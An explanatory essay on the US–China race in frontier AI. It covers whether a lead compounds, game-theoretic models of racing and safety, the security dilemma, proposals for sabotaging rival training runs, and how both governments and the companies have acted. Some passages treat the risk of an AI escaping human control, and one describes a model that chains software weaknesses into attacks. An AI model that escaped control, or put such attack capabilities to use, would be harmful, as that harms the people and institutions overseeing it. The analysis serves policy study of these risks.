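# The US–China race in frontier AI and whether a lead compounds

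## The competitors and the claim that a lead compounds

American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the world's most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence, and the Americans have so far stayed ahead. Every model at the frontier of capability from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Chinese models have followed some months behind. Many people in Washington and in the American companies believe that a lead in AI compounds, meaning that being ahead helps a country pull further ahead, so a country that falls far enough behind may never catch up. Others think that following is easier than leading, and expect the gap to hold or shrink. A government that believes a lead compounds has a stronger reason to hurry, and less room for caution, than one that doesn't.

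### The developers

Five American companies matter most. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Google develops Gemini through its laboratory Google DeepMind. The other two are Meta, which owns Facebook, and Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok. Some recent news coverage calls xAI "SpaceXAI".

80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* divides China's developers into large technology firms and a handful of start-ups. Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud computing company, makes the Qwen models. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, runs the chatbot Doubao, which has about 380 million monthly users; ChatGPT has more than twice that many weekly users. Among the start-ups, DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou, and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, is based in Beijing. Z.ai, also called Zhipu, makes the GLM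 series.

Most of these Chinese companies have released their best work as open-weight models. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers adjusted during training, and once a company publishes them, anyone can download the model, run it and modify it. The leading American companies mostly keep their weights private and sell access to their models over the internet. This difference has begun to shrink, since Alibaba kept the weights of its larger Qwen 4 model private.

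### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, so a model can lose the label without changing. Training one has two main stages. In the first, pre-training, the developer runs an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, through the model and adjusts its parameters until it predicts the text well. A large model has hundreds of billions of parameters or more. In the second, reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model problems, often in mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the answer, and adjusts the parameters to make the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. After training, the company runs the model for its users, a step called inference.

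Each of these steps uses compute, the processing power of specialised chips, as do the many experiments that precede and shape a big training run. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, illustrates how more compute improves a model in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. In his example, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent and a $100 million model 60 per cent. Better algorithms lower the cost of reaching each level. If researchers make training twice as efficient, the developer reaches 40 per cent for $5 million. Amodei argues that companies rarely keep the saving and instead spend the same money to train a better model.

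Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Results depend heavily on the tasks. In early October 2026 an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese model only 3 per cent behind the best American one on the LiveBench benchmark, the smallest gap on record, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). By late November another firm, Artificial Analysis, scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 points and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47 on its own index, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. American companies released new models in between, and Artificial Analysis changed its method, so the two figures are not evidence of a sudden Chinese collapse. Epoch AI tries to reduce the dependence on any single test with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI),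 which estimates one score from many benchmarks.

The capability gap is the difference between two models' scores, and the lag is how many months ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6 on the ECI. OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 when it came out in mid-April of that year, so the lag was about seven and a half months. The capability gap between DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's newest model that December, was about 7.4 points. All of these scores have error margins of several points. If the whole field speeds up, the gap in points can widen while the follower stays seven months behind. The lag also doesn't measure how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, which can only be forecast.

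### From the 2017 plan to late 2026

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The most important American response came in October 2022, when the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and equipment for making them. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of those chips, could still sell China a less capable model, the H800, until the department revised the rules a year later.

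For some time the controls seemed to have settled which country would lead. Then, on 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American systems at reasoning tasks. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 per cent, and some in the industry spoke of a "Sputnik moment" (Ostrovsky, 2026, *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI*). Later that year the Trump administration titled its AI action plan "Winning the Race".

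In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find weaknesses in software and chain them into an attack without human help. Anthropic says that Firefox's developers, with the model's help, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Because of the model, many observers came to believe that a lead of even a few months could matter for national security, since whoever has such a system first can repair its own software or break into someone else's.

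China's response was quick but partial. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights later that month. The company described it as comparable to the best American models. Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), an interview with the think tank's senior fellow Chris McGuire, reports that a joint assessment by the American and British governments put K3 closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities. The White House alleged that Moonshot had trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and had used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance and credits its own changes to the model's architecture. K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's list in July. By mid-September it had dropped to ninth, behind newer American models, according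 to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

On 19 November a new American rule began to restrict Chinese start-ups' use of advanced chips in data centres outside China. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month but did not, and Moonshot expected that its next one, Kimi K4, could slip to the middle of 2027. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story in The Business Times, cites unnamed people for both details, and the Kimi K4 delay is still a forecast. The same people also blamed American companies' defences against distillation. Within two months, reports had gone from a record-low gap to Chinese delays, and neither is much of a basis for a long-run trend.

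### The claim in its proponents' words

Anthropic set out the compounding claim in May 2026 in *2028*, a policy paper with two scenarios for that year. *2028* argues that a company with more compute can run more experiments and so find more algorithmic improvements, each of which lets it get more out of all its chips. In this way, "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage", and then into a durable lead in AI itself. AI models also do a growing share of AI research, so the company with the best model increasingly has the best help with its research too, which reinforces its lead.

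The paper also describes a slower loop through markets and diplomacy. A clear lead makes the United States a more attractive partner, the partnerships widen the market for American AI, and scientific talent moves to where the frontier is. Anthropic thinks that the right policies could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by 2028. These are tighter export controls (the American and allied rules on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China), action against distillation, and support for exports of American AI. In its favourable scenario, the lead is still growing in 2028, and China does not reach the capabilities that American companies release that year until 2029 or 2030.

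Amodei had made a more tentative version of the argument sixteen months earlier, in 2025. He wrote that there was "at least the possibility" that a temporary lead could become "a durable advantage", because AI systems can help make smarter ones. He also said it was unclear whether an American monopoly on the most powerful models would last.

A lead compounds only if the leader finds improvements faster than the follower can find, copy or buy them. If a new training method doubles what every chip can do, and both countries soon have it, the ratio between their effective compute stays the same. Anthropic's own paper says that Chinese companies have remained close in recent years despite a large shortage of chips. It attributes this to their talent, to smuggled chips and chips in foreign data centres, and to distillation. So the paper does not claim that the American lead in models has compounded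 so far. It predicts that the lead would compound if governments shut off China's supplies.

Anthropic also has a commercial stake. Claude competes with cheaper Chinese models, and the measures Anthropic recommends would hold back Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, which it accuses of distilling Claude. Its position gives it knowledge that outsiders lack, including about attempts to copy its models, but also means the claim needs support from people who would not gain from the policy.

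### Rival views

A rival account emphasises the advantages of coming second. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares the Chinese companies to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader and meets less wind. They learn which methods work before paying to test them, with help from researchers' blog posts and gossip. They can also buy specialised training data a few months late, at a fraction of the original price, and train on the outputs of American models. The essay estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind without these advantages. On this view, a lead partly undoes itself, because every advance gives the follower something new to copy. But copying the leader is not enough to overtake it, so the account explains how a follower stays close better than how one takes over. Like Anthropic's paper, the essay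 holds that China's position depends on American models. The two differ over how far policy could end that dependence and what would happen if American companies slowed down.

McGuire describes China as "not falling further behind" and as using every available means to stay about six to eight months back, while becoming more reliant on American technology. This view has some support. In January 2025 Amodei judged DeepSeek's V3, the model from which R1 was built, to be close to American models seven to ten months older, and estimates from 2026 are similar. A steady lag suggests that the leader's advantages and the follower's have roughly cancelled out, but that balance may not last once the chip rules change or AI takes over more of the research.

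Other critics think the frontier is the wrong thing to watch. Daniel Remler, of the Center for a New American Security in Washington, argues that cheap Chinese models are spreading through the developing world and that this influence may count for as much as having the best model. If switching becomes harder with time, the United States could keep the better technology and still lose influence over much of the world. Bloomberg published his argument, and the news agency ПРАЙМ reported it in Russian in *Китай обгоняет США в гонке ИИ за счет дешевых моделей, пишет Bloomberg* (2026). The lead Remler describes would also compound, but it is a lead in customers, and China might hold it. Anthropic ranks model capability first among four fronts of the competition, ahead of adoption at home, distribution abroad and political resilience, but accepts that faster adoption could outweigh a deficit in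 capability.

Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher whom Ostrovsky interviewed, points out that people use the word "race" for several different contests: to put AI to work in the economy, to build robots, or to create human-like general intelligence. Even Anthropic's paper warns that the word wrongly implies a finish line. Beijing's AI+ Initiative focuses on bringing AI into industry and government, and analysts dispute whether China's leaders are racing towards general intelligence. If they are not, some of the lag may reflect what China has chosen to pursue. That explanation fits the companies less well, since Moonshot measures Kimi K3 against the best American models, and DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, complained in July 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money.

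## Why fear of falling behind makes developers hurry

Testing a new model and researching how to control it take time. A developer that skips some of this work can release sooner, which is more tempting when a rival is close. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) worked out how much safety developers could give up in such a race. Their model of the race is very simple, and most later work on AI races starts from it.

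### A race in which caution costs speed

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, a number representing its skill and resources. Each also chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its speed is its capability minus its safety level. The fastest team builds the AI and the race ends. The probability that the AI works as intended equals the winner's safety level, whatever precautions the losers took. A winner at 0.3 therefore has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster, which is equally bad for everyone.

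A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 minus its enmity toward the rival, which runs from 0 to 1. A team with no enmity doesn't mind who wins, while a team with enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. Call the leader's safety level *s*, its lead in capability *Δ* and the enmity *e*. The laggard can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*. It then wins, and the AI works with a probability of about *s* − *Δ*, which is also what the laggard can expect to gain. If it stays behind, the leader wins and the laggard's expected value is (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking pays if *s* − *Δ* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* being greater than *Δ*/*e*. The most safety that the leader can afford is therefore its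 lead divided by the enmity, and never more than 1:

*s* = min(1, *Δ*/*e*)

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither team gains by changing only its own choice. The laggard cuts its precautions until it matches the leader's speed, so the leader would lose the race if it became any more careful.

Capability and safety are measured on the same scale, so a lead of 0.2 equals the speed a team would gain by skipping a fifth of all possible precautions. With that lead and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. Halving the enmity doubles the leader's safety to 0.4. If the lead and the enmity are both 0.5, the leader can take every precaution and still win. Nobody has measured the enmity between Washington and Beijing or placed the American lead on this scale, so the formula helps predict the direction of each effect but gives little indication of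 its size.

Adding competitors usually raises the risk of disaster, because the leader is then more likely to have someone close behind. If enmity is 1, capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and everyone knows everyone's position, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. This matters for the US–China race because each country has several companies that also race each other.

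### When rivals can see each other

Knowing more about a rival can make the race more dangerous. For two teams with enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, formulas from Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of disaster of zero when neither team knows any capability, even its own, 33 per cent when each knows only its own, and 42 per cent when both know both. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if the other is weak too. When both capabilities are known, even a strong leader takes risks if the laggard is close. But with enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1.5, the risk is slightly lower when teams know both capabilities (30 per cent) than when they know only their own (about 33 per cent).

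The faster team always wins in this model, which is a strong assumption about research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager add chance to the race in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). The faster state is more likely to win, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how much a small advantage in speed improves its chances. If decisiveness is infinite, the leader's safety is again its lead divided by the enmity. If decisiveness is low, a state gains very little by cutting corners on safety, so both stay careful.

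Decisiveness also determines whether public information makes the race safer. In the main simulation, public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is above about 6, where a state that is 0.2 faster wins about 77 per cent of the time. Below that, public information makes the race safer, because a state that can see it is far behind has little reason to gamble.

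The missile race of the 1950s is one of the paper's examples. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, but he offered no evidence. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961, when the Americans discovered their mistake, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 they had more than 1,000. The case fits the model but doesn't test it, because it was chosen as an illustration and the buildup continued for years after the Americans discovered the error.

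*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a close race is sometimes safer than an uneven one. A laggard gives up if it is hopelessly behind or can live with losing. But a capable laggard that badly wants to avoid losing will deploy a risky technology early, and the danger falls if it catches up. The paper compares this laggard to a runner who is a little too far back to win fairly but close enough to win by cheating. Robert Trager also worked on a model in which states learn over time and can choose to wait.

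A larger lead may not always mean more safety. China is some months behind and has strong companies and a hostile rival, so it seems more likely to cut corners on safety than to give up. If so, a somewhat wider American lead might increase the risk, and only a much wider one would reduce it.

### The security dilemma

In all of these models, the players know what the other side wants, but governments usually don't. International relations scholars call it a security dilemma when the steps one state takes to protect itself make another state less safe. The second state responds, and the first takes the response as proof that it was right to worry.

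The political scientist Robert Jervis described in the 1970s how this can turn into a spiral. Each government knows its own intentions are defensive and assumes the other government knows it too, so it sees a hostile reaction as aggression. Two countries that would both prefer to be left alone can therefore end up in an arms race. Jervis thought the dilemma was milder when defence was easier than attack and when each side could tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

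AI does badly on the second of these conditions. A data centre looks much the same whether its chips are running a chatbot or searching for weaknesses in another country's software. An American may support chip controls as a precaution, but in Beijing this may look like an attempt to keep China poor and weak. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) describes the whole effect of such models on international security as an information problem, in which states don't accurately know each other's intentions. AI capability is also harder to measure than a missile arsenal, because it can't be counted in a similar way and tests of it are imprecise.

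Outsiders also see only what a company releases. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws lessons from games about an AI race, warns that people who rely on public information probably have a limited or flawed picture. Theft of model weights or secret algorithms was among the most common events in all of the games. A government therefore has to guess at a rival's unreleased models and thefts, and it will tend to guess high if underestimating the rival seems the worse mistake. The Manhattan Project is a precedent. American scientists raced to build the atomic bomb partly because they feared a German one, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known Germany would fail.

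In their October paper, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that the United States may be making a similar mistake now. They warn that in a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), the United States could lose, the race could set off a war, or people could lose control of the AI. They doubt that China is racing for superintelligence, at least judging by what it says and does in public. They note that much of the lobbying for a race comes from American technology companies, which benefit from it. But if China comes to believe that the United States is racing, it may feel that it has to race as well.

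A Chinese government racing in secret would look the same from outside as one that wasn't racing, so American officials can't be expected to rely on the absence of public evidence. The argument does show, however, that the American belief that China is racing could lead China to race.

### Why every month seems to count

The belief that a lead compounds adds to the pressure to hurry. Suppose a delay today puts a developer one month behind. If, for illustration, the gap doubles every year, it will grow to eight months in three years. If the gap stays constant, it will still be one month, and if followers halve it every year, it will shrink to about four days. A developer who expects the gap to double therefore has more reason to skip a two-month safety test than one who expects it to halve.

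A developer that believes a lead compounds expects a loss to be permanent, which raises enmity in the models. It also expects a small lead now to decide who is ahead later, which raises decisiveness. Both make a rational developer less careful, even if the belief is false. A follower that shares the belief has even more reason to hurry than the leader, because it expects its position to get worse with every year it waits.

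In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, finds this reasoning behind much of AI policy since 2022. He calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the view that every extra month of speed helps national security more than oversight could by reducing risk. Abiri points out that this view depends on leads lasting, and he thinks they don't, because AI capabilities spread within months. A country that gives up its safeguards therefore gets only a brief advantage, in his view.

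That is a good reply to anyone who wants to hurry because they think a lead lasts. It is weaker against someone who thinks even a few months' lead matters, as many observers of Claude Mythos Preview do. Abiri would answer that safeguards needn't slow development much, and that without them dangerous capabilities soon reach the rival too.

### Can a leader spend its lead on safety?

Some people who worry about AI safety draw the opposite conclusion from the same models. If a wider lead lets the leader do more safety work, they argue, the United States should make its lead as wide as possible. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it when necessary, for example by doing extra safety work when AI began to improve itself rapidly. Washington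 could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Amodei told ChinaTalk that his concern about a race and his support for export controls "aren't really opposed", because he worries about a race between equals.

More recent modelling supports part of this. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race or pause. It assumes that an AI built by a racing state has a 15 per cent chance of escaping control, while a pause removes the risk. If the leader is 0.2 ahead, the loser gets nothing, and losing control is twice as bad as winning is good, the paper's formulas imply that the leader does better to pause whatever its rival does, as long as uncertainty about the technology is fairly low.

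The laggard, however, does better to race. The leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both raced, but only 62 per cent if it paused alone. So a lead does encourage caution, but pausing makes it considerably more likely that the laggard will build the AI, with its own precautions. The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which wants superintelligence prohibited for now. Its result is still fairly awkward for both camps, since self-interest favours pausing for the leader but racing for the laggard.

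A leader will find it especially hard to give up part of a lead that compounds. In the earlier example, the lead doubles every year. If it is six months now and the leader stops for three months of safety work while the rival carries on, three months remain. A year later the lead is six months instead of twelve. The more strongly a developer believes in compounding, the more of its future lead a pause seems to give up, and there is never an obvious point at which the lead is big enough. Armstrong's model leaves this out because its race happens only once, so the leader has no future lead to protect.

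An American company may be months ahead of the best Chinese one but only weeks ahead of another American company. However wide the national lead, it can't slow down by several months without losing to its domestic rival, unless the government or an agreement makes the others slow down too. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the present administration would make them do so. They think it wants global dominance in AI and has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would do what people want. They add that an American monopoly on such a system could help a dictator at home.

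Defenders of the argument reply that the leader needn't hurry if it can slow its rival instead, as Anthropic proposes, since chip controls don't require American laboratories to take shortcuts. They also argue that safety measures would have little effect on the race. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates the effect of safety advocates' concrete demands at "maybe 1-2%", compared with a tenfold American advantage in compute. That estimate doesn't cover a pause by one side, but according to the essay, most people who want a pause want China to be part of it.

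The reply that safety requires little sacrifice is quite persuasive for ordinary measures such as testing and reporting. But if they require so little, a leader can also adopt them with a narrow lead, so they are no argument for widening it. A wide lead matters only if safety requires months of delay, which is also when using up the lead becomes painful. In the formula, slowing the rival makes the leader safer only if enmity stays the same. If new controls raise the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety stays at 0.4. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American efforts to hold back Chinese developers have done this kind of harm by raising the risk of conflict and hindering a common framework for safety.

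### A rival that won't wait

Enmity could also lead to something more drastic than cutting corners. If a lead compounds, the trailing state can expect to fall further behind every year, so it has a reason to act against the leader early, while it still can. That reason grows stronger as the leader argues more convincingly that its rival will never catch up. International relations scholars call this the logic of preventive war.

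Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (formerly Google's chief executive) and Alexandr Wang predict in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state making a bid for dominance through AI would face sabotage, ranging from covert cyberattacks on its training runs to physical strikes on its data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Because each side can wreck the other's project, neither should be able to win by racing ahead, and a government that understands this has less reason to try. They also warn that officials who fear falling behind might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control".

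If they are right, the plan to use a lead to take time over safety has a serious problem, because the leader would be doing so just when its rival had most to gain from an attack. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes that China would not strike first, and that Washington could then frighten Beijing into accepting its terms or remove the Chinese government without unbearable losses.

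Rendall and his co-authors are unsure whether a preventive attack is likely. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and politicians may well dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a determined rival, and bombing data centres would mean attacking a country with nuclear weapons over something that looks harmless. But the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might take a similar risk if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

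Another weakness of deterrence by sabotage is that each side has to know roughly how far the other has got. A state that sees too little may act too late, or attack a project that was no threat. Nuclear rivals could watch for missiles and test explosions, but decisive progress in AI might happen on chips that were already running, with no visible change outside the building. So the threat of sabotage probably makes an open sprint less attractive, but it also rewards secrecy and seems a poor foundation for a long and careful pause.

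### Lowering enmity by agreement

The formula divides the lead by the enmity, so halving the enmity does as much for safety as doubling the lead. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between countries, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. None of these gives the other side a reason to strike first. Roussel and colleagues reach a similar result by considering how much more the winner gains than the loser. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, their formulas imply that a mutual pause is stable only if the harm from losing control would be at least 1.6 times the value of victory. If the loser would keep 30 per cent of that value, 0.8 times is enough.

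Those figures apply when each state expects the other to pause. A state that expects its rival to race should pause only if losing control would be at least about 8.9 times as bad as victory would be good. When that ratio is between 1.6 and 8.9, both states would be better off pausing together, but each is afraid to pause alone, so a pause depends heavily on whether each can check what the other is doing. Rendall and colleagues regard verification as a central difficulty, and they expect better algorithms eventually to make superintelligence possible on ordinary hardware, which would be far harder to monitor.

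The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that a bargain can work without much friendship. Nuclear powers offered civilian technology to countries that promised not to build weapons, and the bomb didn't spread as rapidly as President Kennedy had predicted. Stafford and Trager (2022) examine whether rivals in a technology race could strike a similar deal. The comparison is imperfect because most countries that accepted were far from having a bomb, while China is close to the AI frontier. Sharing technology with a close rival also shrinks the lead. If sharing cuts the lead from 0.2 to 0.1, enmity has to fall by more than half to make anyone safer.

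Sharing safety methods avoids most of this problem. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Rendall and colleagues want governments to treat research on controlling AI the same way, and a country can begin without a treaty. Stafford and colleagues warn that making a risky technology somewhat safer can tempt a state to deploy it when it would otherwise have waited. In their model this is less of a problem between bitter rivals, who are more willing to take the risk anyway.

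## What governments and companies have done out of fear of falling behind

American officials and executives often say they fear losing to China, but it is hard to show that this fear changed what they did, because most of them also had commercial or political reasons to want fewer rules and faster releases. The fear has most clearly affected regulation in Washington. Inside the companies, the pressure to hurry comes at least as much from American rivals as from China, and two of the leading companies slowed down despite that pressure in the summer of 2026.

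### Washington's case against regulation

Soon after he took office in January 2025, President Trump used his own authority to cancel his predecessor's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. The White House called the order's requirements "onerous" and said they threatened American technological leadership, as Abiri recounts. Trump then ordered the plan that became "Winning the Race". That May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and supporters warned that without it the country would lose an arms race with China. Despite those warnings, the ban never became law, and California later passed its own law on frontier models, SB 53.

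Democrats have mostly accepted the aim of beating China and argued about the means. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both said they wanted to win. Cruz thought European-style rules would get in the way, while many Democrats say good rules can help American companies.

David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, argued for speed by saying that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts" (quoted by 80,000 Hours). That lag is a measure of the past, and it has stayed at roughly the same size since early 2025. For every month to count, it must also be true that a month's delay would bring China a month closer, and that being a month closer would matter.

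Fear of China has shaped American policy most where acting on it had few drawbacks, and the administration has been less strict about chips than about regulation. Trump was open to selling China Nvidia's H200 chips, and by mid-September he had not taken tougher action against smuggling or punished Chinese companies for distillation, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. A government that thought every month counted would presumably try to deny China anything that saved it a month. One reason for this leniency is that Beijing can retaliate by withholding rare earths, metals used in missiles and drones. The new rule on overseas data centres came only in November.

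Trump's language hardened in September 2026, when leading AI executives began to call for a slower pace. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters in Ireland on 13 September (Reuters, cited in CoinGape, *China Slams Anthropic CEO’s AI Slowdown Plan*). Two weeks later he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that his government opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology, though he also said AI had "some bad elements" that people had to manage very carefully (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence'*, 2026).

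### What companies asked for and what they changed

Technology companies used China as an argument against regulation years before ChatGPT. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony said that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2025, when the federal government asked for advice on its action plan, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and said that a patchwork of state rules could undermine American leadership. Google asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models. Abiri cites these statements as evidence that companies use national security arguments to resist oversight.

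The day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* treats this as part of a long campaign that served the industry. But Wang also co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warned against a bid for dominance. Such lobbying shows what companies wanted from the government, but it is weak evidence about whether they were afraid or whether fear made them less careful with their models.

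There is less evidence that companies have changed their own conduct. Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to use AI for weapons at about the time its executives began saying that democracies should lead in AI. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the company would "pull up some releases". He directly linked the faster releases to a Chinese rival, but didn't say that OpenAI would shorten any tests. The strongest report of shortened testing came in April 2025, when the *Financial Times* wrote that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models for safety, where they had once had months. The newspaper's sources blamed competition, and the rivals it named were Google, Meta and xAI. OpenAI said that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

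In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it intends to have before it develops more capable models. The company had previously promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor reported the change as a way to avoid slowing development. The leader behaves similarly in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, where a larger lead allows the leader to be more cautious. The new policy changes what Anthropic promises to do in a close race, but it is not evidence that the company has released a model with weaker safeguards.

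The belief that a lead compounds has also helped to raise money. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls one form of this belief the "dominance doctrine", which holds that whoever first automates AI research will gain a lead that nobody can close, and then overwhelming military power. The paper quotes an Anthropic pitch to investors, reported by TechCrunch in 2023, which said that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". The best models of those years have already been surpassed several times, and no single company has stayed in front.

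### Rivals at home

Epoch AI found that first place on its Epoch Capabilities Index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median stay in first place was about seven weeks. Each new leader was American until at least the end of 2025. Some of the changes may be noise, given the scores' margins of error, and first place also changes when companies release models at different times of the year. Even so, seven weeks is a small fraction of the lag between the United States and China.

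If an American company holds back a finished model for two months of extra testing, it will probably lose first place to another American company. The best Chinese developer, which was six or seven months behind, will still be four or five months behind. If Anthropic's new policy measures Anthropic's lead against OpenAI and Google as well as Chinese companies, Anthropic will seldom have the significant lead that would oblige it to pause.

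These companies also compete with each other. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes "a handful of unencumbered tech companies in an outright race" for market share and capital, and points out that Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, was winning. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still have most of their present reasons to release early if China had no AI industry. If OpenAI were the only American developer, with DeepSeek and Moonshot six months behind, it could spend months on each release and stay ahead.

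Competition among American companies explains the speed of their releases better than competition with China does. Fear of China has more influence on whether the government makes the companies slow down together, because American politicians repeatedly give it as their reason for not doing so.

### Whether China is racing

Chinese policymakers want AI to improve factories, hospitals, schools and public services, according to Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow who testified to a House committee in April. He says they are not trying to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of work, and are running several races of their own. One is for efficiency, because Chinese developers have to get more out of fewer chips. Another is for adoption, where Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website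 for sharing AI models. The third is for AI in the physical world. Unitree, a Chinese company, said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and such technology is a key target of a new $138 billion state venture fund.

The difference in spending is consistent with this. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $650 billion in 2026 alone. But Chan attributes China's choices partly to shortages of chips and capital, so they are weak evidence of what China would do if it had plenty of both.

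Critics of the race story think Americans largely invented it. The Cairo Review traces much of it to policymakers and think tanks in the United States, who assumed that whoever reached something like AGI first would win everything. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called his 2025 paper on the subject *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. But he accepts, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, that AI might at some point let a leader keep its advantage indefinitely.

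This criticism applies less clearly to the Chinese companies. DeepSeek talks about achieving AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective. China's leaders also talk about competition. In 2018 Xi Jinping told senior officials to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies, and in April 2025 he called AI a strategic technology and urged them to master advanced chips and basic software. The computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, that AI was a commanding height in the competition among major powers.

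Beijing has also loosened its rules. A 2023 draft of its generative AI regulations would have required companies to get a licence before offering any such service and to ensure that their models' output was accurate. The final version dropped both requirements but kept strict censorship and security assessments. Abiri sees this as the same sacrifice of regulation that Washington has made. But he warns that Chinese officials deliberate in private, so outsiders have to infer their motives from speeches and changes to the rules. A ministry might drop an accuracy requirement simply because no company could meet it.

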